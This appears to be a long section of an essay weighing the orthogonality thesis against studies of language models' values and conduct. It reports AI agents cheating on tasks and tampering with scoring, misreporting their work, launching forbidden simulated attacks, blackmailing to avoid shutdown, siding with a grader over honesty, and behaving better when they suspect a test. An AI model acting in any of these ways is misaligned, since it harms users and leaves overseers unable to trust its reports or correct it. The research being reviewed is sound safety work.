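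The argument is strongest as a prediction about a particular training method. A system that learns mainly by imitating people and then by pleasing them will probably behave much more like a person than like a paperclip maximizer. That counts against the independence claim for such systems, though only measurements of language models' values can show how far the resemblance goes. The argument doesn't refute the training claim, because further training for some measurable result could move a model away from what it learned from text. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole that earns reward without doing what its designers wanted.

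Of the three kinds of selection, this one favours the goals that are best for people, but what pleases users can also harm them. Heylighen warns that models tend to flatter users, and that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, with results including psychosis and suicide.

Heylighen also makes an exception for AIs that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, and those that spread fastest survived, they could evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. Such an AI might be as intelligent as a helpful one, so on Heylighen's account the difference between them would come from what they were selected for, and greater intelligence would only make the self-copying AI more dangerous.

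## What comparisons between AI models show about capability and values

If capability shaped values, strong language models should differ from weak ones in what they prefer and how they behave, and researchers have compared existing models on both. More capable models state more similar preferences, but not reliably better ones. Behavior still varies greatly, even among strong models. These comparisons can't settle the possibility claim, which concerns every agent that could exist, but they are evidence about the independence claim and the training claim.

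### Turning choices into a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

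They then looked for a utility scale that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for wavering. The scale predicts that

> P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. The researchers use a computer to find the averages and variances that best fit the model's answers, then check whether these also predict choices they held back.

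No utility scale can fit circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The fit also improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

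The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities tended to be, even when the models came from different families. This is evidence against the independence claim for current language models, because a model's capability helps predict its stated preferences.

Some of the preferences were bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results come from a single model, so they can't show that capability causes such preferences. Across models, the more capable ones tended to be more opposed to having their values changed, which is consistent with the story of Gandhi and the pill and is worrying if those values are bad. They also tended to have less liking for outcomes in which AIs gain power by coercion, which is reassuring. Most models had similar,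 left-leaning political preferences, and readers will differ on whether that is bad.

The exchange rates between lives are less certain than they look. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

> *U*(*N* lives) = *a* · ln *N* + *b*

and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(difference in *b* / *a*). A difference of 0.46 gives a rate of about 10 to 1 when *a* is 0.2, but only 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore seem to value lives very unequally because of a slight preference between countries.

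### When models have to do what they choose

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models from ten developers to choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The more capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences, at least when choosing which questions to answer.

The models also had similar preferences among types of question, with a correlation of about 0.79 between the rankings of a typical pair. They ranked explaining concepts high and making ethical judgements or recommending products low. They agreed less about professional work, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had almost nothing in common. Models of similar capability tended to have similar preferences. If that pattern holds, capability helps predict a model's preferences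 even where models in general don't agree.

Few of these preferences look like moral progress. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. When given a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. This aversion to tedious work grew with capability. Wang and colleagues point out that developers have no obvious reason to train it, since customers want AIs to do tedious work. This fits the training claim, because an unintended preference grew stronger with capability.

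Models that say similar things may still act differently. When Wang and colleagues invited models to write about anything they liked, 336 of 400 essays were "contemplative", and memory was the most popular theme. Given web access and a computer to use in their "free time", Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who found nearly perfect agreement between models' stated values but large gaps between those values and what the models did.

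Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether AI models' stated preferences can motivate them. Utility scales fitted to seven models' choices predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. But offering the models outcomes they preferred as incentives to do better work had no reliable effect. A person who says she would love a holiday in Japan will usually work harder to win one. If a model doesn't work harder for what it says it prefers, its utility scale may summarize how it answers a certain kind of question without describing anything it pursues.

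### Whether the preferences are consistent

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reused some outcomes from *Utility Engineering* in a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive. For example, the versions might range from a country slightly relaxing its limits on worship to the country guaranteeing full religious freedom. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A model with consistent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

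On average, 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. Models that compared two versions directly picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding which version was better. Greater capability didn't reliably help. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores to 59 and 74 per cent.

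The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. Each sequence has six steps, so if dips occurred independently in 8 per cent of steps, about 61 per cent of sequences would pass (0.92^6). Ajayi and colleagues also found that the models mostly chose better versions more often. The models therefore have preferences with a general direction, but these are too inconsistent to support precise conclusions, such as an exact exchange rate between lives. *Utility Engineering*'s claim that coherence grows with capability seems to depend on which test is used.

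Other researchers found similar problems with different questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models several kinds of numerical question about the same offers, and no model's answers fitted a single utility scale. Changing the kind of question sometimes reversed which offer a model preferred.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, raise a doubt about whether models' values converge. They showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as an act of cruelty and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Only 36 of 60 sets of answers fitted any single ranking of moral principles, and only eight did so decisively. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or left the model without one. When they averaged each model's answers, however, four of the five models had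 nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. The averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

Averaging can do this because it hides large biases. Suppose a model picks cruelty as worse 95 per cent of the time when cruelty comes first, and 15 per cent of the time when it comes second. Its average of 55 per cent looks like a mild, steady view that cruelty is worse, although the order of the options decided most of its answers. *Utility Engineering* also averages over both orders, so some of the similarity it found could come from this averaging. This concern is weaker for two reasons. Wasson and colleagues tested models without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the order of the options and still found that models had similar preferences.

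### Cheating among strong models

Models' behavior on tasks is better evidence than their answers to questions about parrots. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

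The table shows the average share of runs in which each model cheated, for six of the 20 models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
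| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Capability doesn't determine conduct, since models of similar ability can cheat at very different rates. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which models ran a vending machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537 on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, so their ability at this task was roughly similar. But in Gray Swan's test, Grok cheated about 12 times as often as Opus, which cheated at the same rate as Fable. As far as conduct reveals goals, this supports the training claim, because it shows that a model can be good at demanding work and still cheat half the time.

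The spread in cheating rates among a few strong models doesn't show that capability and conduct are independent. Suppose ten weak models cheat in 20 to 70 per cent of runs, averaging 45 per cent, and ten strong models cheat in 0 to 50 per cent, averaging 15 per cent. Some of the strong models cheat more than some of the weak ones, but their average is 30 percentage points lower, so capability still helps predict conduct. To test the independence claim, researchers would have to compare the averages for many models at different levels of capability.

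The results also suggest that the developer matters. According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google may have changed how it trains its models as well as making them more capable.

A company's newer model can also behave worse than its older ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, simulated cybersecurity exercises in which some computer systems were off limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

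A low cheating rate on one test does not guarantee honesty elsewhere. In the vending machine business, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better deals from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok concealed duplicate shipments. Measured rates also depend on what the testers can detect. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats its figures as lower limits because this monitor may miss some cheating.

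### Whether models have stable final goals

All four versions of the orthogonality thesis concern agents with goals. If a language model has no stable final goal, its preferences and rate of cheating describe how it tends to behave in certain situations and don't directly measure a final goal.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines this by dividing models' errors into two kinds. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, and one that wanders above and below the right weight has variance. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make errors of the first kind, erring in the same direction each time. The paper defines a model's incoherence as

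> incoherence = error due to variance / total error

so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely erratic. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

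This seems to conflict with the finding that capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences, but the tasks are very different. A model that gives consistent one-letter answers may still act inconsistently over hours of work. Erratic errors also don't prove that a model lacks a steady goal, since a beginner at chess blunders unpredictably but still wants to win every game. The paper gives a reason to doubt that today's models resemble a paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't show that a more capable model couldn't resemble one.

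A model's behaviour can depend heavily on its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the fault or cheat by writing code that tricked the test, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

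The agents were copies of one model with the same training, so differences in capability can't explain the jump from 7 to 94 per cent. Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

The OpenAI model may have no settled attitude to cheating and follow whatever its teammates do, or it may have a perfectly stable goal. An agent that wanted above all to get its work accepted might cheat after seeing from the record that cheating succeeds. In support of this second explanation, Vaid found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when simply told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and weren't told this. A goal of acceptance doesn't fully explain the cheating, because 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw. Vaid suggests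 that agents also learned how to cheat from the record, which contained working code that passed the test.

The change in behaviour didn't last long. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on what the agent had just read, as one would expect if a model's apparent goals come partly from its situation.

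### Shared training data

Capable models might have similar values because capability leads minds towards those values, or because developers trained the models on similar material. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is a main cause of the convergence they found. Heylighen makes a similar argument, that language models take on human values along with human knowledge. Students who revise from the same textbook give similar exam answers, and the best students' answers are the most similar because they learned the book most thoroughly. In the same way, agreement among capable models trained on similar writing isn't evidence that their values are right, or that equally capable models trained on different material would share them.

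*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' methods also matter. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. The larger commercial models clustered at the edge of the range of human values or beyond it. Of 12 such models the paper describes in detail, nine were closest to a type of person who values excitement, power and independence. Only about one person in ten is of this type. Among ten smaller, openly available models, only one was closest to it.

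Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to the text that models learn from and to the later training that makes them helpful and safe. The later training moved different families of models in different directions. Six of the nine similar commercial models come from OpenAI, so those six may be alike because the same people made them.

A small trial used base models in an attempt to remove the influence of the later training. These models have learned to predict text but haven't been trained on human feedback. In a fictional scenario, they advised against using an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour in 82 per cent of 50 runs. The trial's author takes this as early evidence that reasoning leads capable systems to ethical conclusions without training them to do so.

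The result is weak evidence for that. It comes from a single scenario about slavery, which is one of the easiest moral questions for base models. Their training text includes a great deal of writing against slavery, so they could reproduce its conclusion without working it out. With only 50 runs, the true rate could also easily be anywhere from 69 to 90 per cent. A better trial would compare weak and strong base models on questions where their training text is divided or mostly wrong.

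Knowing how capable one of today's language models is helps to predict its answers, so the two are not independent in these models, even if shared training explains the link. But if shared training does explain it, there is little basis for forecasting that the link will hold for AIs trained differently, for instance mainly by trial and error. To find out how much the training contributes, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

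### Models that suspect a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, and capable models are good at recognizing tests. In an evaluation AISI reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but the suspicion makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

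Differences in how well models recognize tests could make capability and good values appear linked. Suppose a weak model and a strong one would both cheat on 40 per cent of real tasks. The weak model never recognizes a test, so it also cheats on 40 per cent of test tasks. The strong model recognizes nine tests out of ten and never cheats in those, so it cheats on only 4 per cent of test tasks. The strong model would appear ten times as honest in testing, although both would cheat equally often on real tasks.

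There is some evidence of this effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. After peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The newer model's cheating rate was therefore 23 percentage points lower without the line and 46 points lower with it, so half of the larger gap depended on telling the models about the test.

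The experiment used one kind of task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Cheating could also be hard to detect. On a wider set of tasks, peralice first thought the automatic grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs by mistake, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported what its code did.

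A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in some comparisons than in others. Wang and colleagues argue that their models could hardly have guessed the "right" answer when choosing between, for example, an estate agent's task and an engineer's, but in a test of cheating the right answer is obvious. A low rate such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent could mean that the model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it thinks it might be in a test. Developers need to know which before they rely on the model at work.

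## What training experiments show about changing a model's values

Researchers can begin to separate the effects of training and capability on a model's values by training the same model towards different values. If a capable model easily takes on bad values and keeps its abilities, its capability can't have been what kept its values good. This is the result we would expect if the good values came from training.

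Researchers have found some evidence that developers can train a model to have whatever values and goals they choose. They have also found some evidence that models lean towards human values whatever developers do, and some that models' values drift towards whatever earns reward.

### Rewards and goals

Dung argues that developers can use reinforcement learning to train even a very sophisticated model to excel at earning almost any reward they specify. He thinks the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal. If it does, final goals and skill are independent in such systems.

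He notes that the argument only works if the reward is not too rare, because training can only reinforce successes that happen. If random attempts succeed once in a billion tries, a million tries have a 99.9 per cent chance of producing no success. He adds that the argument may not cover systems that learn purely from examples, since it is harder to say what their final goals are. Language models learn from text first and go through reinforcement learning later, so the argument covers them only in part.

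A bigger problem is that a trained system may not pursue what its reward function measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It earned full reward in training, so the developers could not tell from the reward that it had learned the wrong thing.

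Some features of a task are more likely than others to become an agent's goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 different training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove the agents' behavior in these environments. A developer may therefore have trouble getting an agent to care about something inconspicuous, even with a reward function that describes it perfectly.

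A system that earns high reward also doesn't necessarily want reward. One of the circling game-players that Dung cites is a racing boat, which OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat had no concept of what was scoring it. He calls its behaviour reward hacking and distinguishes it from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on that reasoning. For example, a model that considers rigging its tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

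*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a simple account of which motives survive training. A motive becomes more common to the extent that it produces behaviour that training reinforces, but its final share also depends on how likely it was at the start. Suppose a model is nine times as likely to be motivated by helping the user as by pleasing the grader. If both motives lead to the same reward, training should leave those odds unchanged. If each round of training instead multiplies the odds in favour of pleasing the grader by 1.1, that motive becomes more common than helping the user in round 24.

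Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that would fit training as well as any motive could, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

Chance also affects the character a model develops in training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs produced different characters. One identified as the "Guardian Angel of China", some professed love for the universe, and one learned to announce that its answer had earned full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they suggest that the same starting point can lead to many different characters. Nobody chose these characters,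 so the variety doesn't show that developers can give a model the goals they want.

### Insecure code and general malice

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to change a capable model's values. Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, which surprised many researchers. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. Of the models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model, showed it most strongly.

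The fine-tuning used about 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with GPT-4o's original training data. On a selected set of questions unrelated to those examples, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original gave none.

Two control experiments help explain the result. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become harmful, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause. Models fine-tuned on code with the same faults also did not become harmful when the requests in the training examples explained that the code was for teaching. The difference apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, since the assistant was deceiving a user in the original examples and helping a teacher in these.

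The effect on capability is less clear. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent answers, so the harmful ones weren't nonsense from a broken model. But a model could still answer coherently after losing some skill at mathematics or planning. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can change a capable model's values, but weaker evidence that it can do so without changing anything else.

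The result is evidence both for and against the orthogonality thesis. A capable, well-behaved model became malicious after very little training, so its knowledge of right and wrong did not prevent the change. This supports the training claim and is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models are naturally drawn back to human values.

On the other hand, the model's values changed together. From training on insecure code, it seems to have learned something closer to "be a bad assistant", which brought other kinds of bad behaviour with it. If its values were independent of each other, the training would have changed only one of them. The model resembles the planning program that counts lives with a minus sign in front, which also uses a human idea of what matters and gets the direction wrong. Developers who tried to produce a pure paperclip maximizer this way might end up with a stock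 villain. Emergent misalignment therefore counts against a completely free choice of goals, at least for models that learn from human writing and for this kind of training. This is not very reassuring, because malice towards people could be worse than indifference.

Højmark and colleagues cite experiments with similar results, in which models that learned to cheat for reward also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Developers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask the model to cheat. This fits with the control experiment about teaching, because a model that cheats when asked to isn't defying anyone. Models trained this way can still carry unwanted behaviour into new situations.

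Nobody can yet predict very well which other tendencies will change when training changes one. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports an experiment on 24 tendencies. The researchers trained models to have more or less of each one and measured the effect on all 24, giving 1,152 combinations. They also invited people to predict the results in advance, and scored each set of predictions by how closely its ranking matched the real one. A perfect theory could have scored about 0.85. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30, the best result if blank predictions count as predictions of no effect. That is far too low for a developer to rely on, but it is well above chance, so the groups of tendencies that change together have some resemblance to human character.

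### How models mix up different kinds of good

One possible reason values move together is that models don't keep different kinds of value apart. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and with high prices. They began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very bad, such as selling counterfeit cancer medicine, to very good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each sentence with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. In another set of sentences, the same actions took place near a cheap or an expensive object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

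People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model's grammar rating was 9.29 for a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water projects and −3.77 for an equally grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop.

The effect on prices was stronger. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of what the objects were worth correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, and much more weakly with the objects' shop prices. Larger commercial models separated morality from grammar, but some still confused morality with price. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the correlation between moral and price ratings was 0.46.

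Cho and colleagues then looked inside the open models. They recorded each network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and calculated

> moral direction = average activity for 48 good actions − average activity for 48 bad actions

A sentence's position along this direction indicates how good the model rates the action. The researchers found directions for grammar and price in the same way, and all three overlapped. When they reversed the moral direction while Qwen2.5 7B was estimating prices, the correlation between its estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information had apparently been interfering with its price estimates.

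Moral value influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price had little influence on their moral ratings. Those moral ratings matched people's closely, with correlations of 0.91 or higher in the models that Cho and colleagues describe in detail. Larger and smaller models mixed up the three kinds of value to almost the same degree. Models that had only learned to predict text also mixed them up, so the confusion doesn't come only from the later training that makes models helpful. Cho and colleagues suspect that one cause is the word "good", which people use for deeds, meals and sentences.

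They also suspect that this explains emergent misalignment, though they have not yet tested the idea. If several kinds of value lie close together inside a model, training that reverses one could reverse others too. Some caution is needed because they measured how models rate things, not what models try to bring about. A model can rate cruelty accurately and still be cruel, like Dung's amoralist.

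*Value Entanglement* is therefore evidence that what models know is drawn towards human values, but only indirect evidence that what they pursue is. It counts against the idea that developers can edit a model's values one at a time. But the same experiment shows that a strong moral sense guarantees little, since the researchers could reverse it with a simple change to the network.

### Siding with the grader

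A model that learns to please its grader may look well behaved as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To detect this, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. In an extreme case, they asked a model for a random odd number but left a stray note in view suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader, so it answered 4.

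Notes like this are an unreliable test, because a capable model may suspect a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs in. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and memos, set in a fictional world where the grader wants one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. For some behaviour *f*, such as using double quotation marks in code, they then measured

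> grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite

In both cases the other authority disagrees with the grader. A model that follows the grader will have a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority will have a negative gap. The disagreement is essential because without it, a model might use double quotation marks because it inferred that users like them too.

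The researchers applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and these copies had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a forbidden tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

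| Copy of o3 | Broke promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late one. On coding tasks, where the choices were about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the average gap also grew during training, though less clearly on some tasks than on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general.

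Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three models, one each to flatter users, the grader and OpenAI's leaders, and the method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They also tested models that others had trained to cheat for reward. In one of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that a model based on Kimi K2.5, which had taken up cheating less thoroughly, changed much less. It also reports that the result about promises held up in another honesty test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

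This is close to a direct test of the training claim, because the copies came from the same training run and method. The late copy was no more committed to honesty than the early one. It was honest or dishonest depending on which it predicted would earn reward. The result also counts against the independence claim, because a copy's stage of training helped to predict whose side it took. Training pulled the model towards reward, and towards human values only when the grader rewarded them.

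The result has limits. The copies tested had none of the safety training that companies give models before releasing them. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake (a final goal, in Bostrom's terms) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (an instrumental goal). The effect may not be general, either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

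### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in experiments with several models and training set-ups. It could help show when, if ever, reinforcement learning pushes models towards reward.

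An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model thinks about its grader. In simplified form,

> change in *p* ∝ *p* · (1 − *p*) · (average reward with such thinking − average reward without it)

When a model trains on a single kind of task, it can learn a trick specific to that task that works as well as thinking about the grader. The bracket then shrinks to zero and *p* stops rising. But a trick for one task is often useless for the next, while reasoning about what will earn reward applies to every task. If practice at this reasoning carries over between tasks, each new task strengthens it further.

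In the model's simulations, a habit with a very low starting value of *p* can still take over if there are enough kinds of task. The number needed rises as *p* falls, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic graph. For example, if a habit that is 100 times rarer needs 10 times as many kinds of task to take over, one that is 10,000 times rarer needs 100 times as many.

The toy model treats thinking about the grader and being good at the task as separate skills that don't help each other, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. One reader objected that it ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If thinking about the grader only adds a step on top of ordinary competence, a model might do better by improving at the task instead. The same reader noted that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training should favour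 general skills of every kind, including harmless ones.

Even so, the prediction matters for the orthogonality thesis, because developers who want broadly capable AIs have to train them on many kinds of task. If that variety encourages reward-seeking, general capability will tend to come with a particular kind of goal, contrary to the thesis's claim that the two are independent. That goal needn't be hostile to people. *Physics of RL* points out that a reward-seeker that sees no grader might do what it thinks a good grader would reward, and so behave well. It might also stop caring how it behaves, and nobody could learn which it would do from tests it knows are graded.

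### Which alignment training carries over

Developers also deliberately train models towards good values, and the results show how much control they have. Researchers at Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of its later work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, and no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test. Newer models are more capable as well as differently trained, so these results alone don't show what caused the improvement.

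Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of training in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the test cut its rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3 per cent. These figures come from Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*.

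A third set of examples was less like the test. In these, a person faces the dilemma of whether to break a rule or evade oversight to get something reasonable. The person asks the AI for advice, and the AI explains what to do and why. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

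Kutasov and colleagues also found that it helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases very similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A model could learn from such cases that blackmail is wrong, or only that this test has a right answer. A model trained on advice to a person in a different predicament is less likely to learn only about the test.

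These results support the view that developers can choose a model's goals fairly freely, within limits. The developers greatly changed the model's conduct by changing what it was trained on, without first making it more capable. The results are also consistent with a modest pull towards human values, since a few million tokens of good advice could hardly teach ethics from nothing. More likely, the training drew on ideas about good conduct that the model had already learned from human writing. Those ideas alone had not prevented the blackmail, so the results also support the training claim.

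To try to produce broad good behaviour, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, in realistic conversations about subjects including health and law. On over 80 per cent of more than 50 separate tests, the model did better than one that had used the same amount of computation on other training. This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with training in some good habits producing others. It also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model worse, if developers reward the right things.

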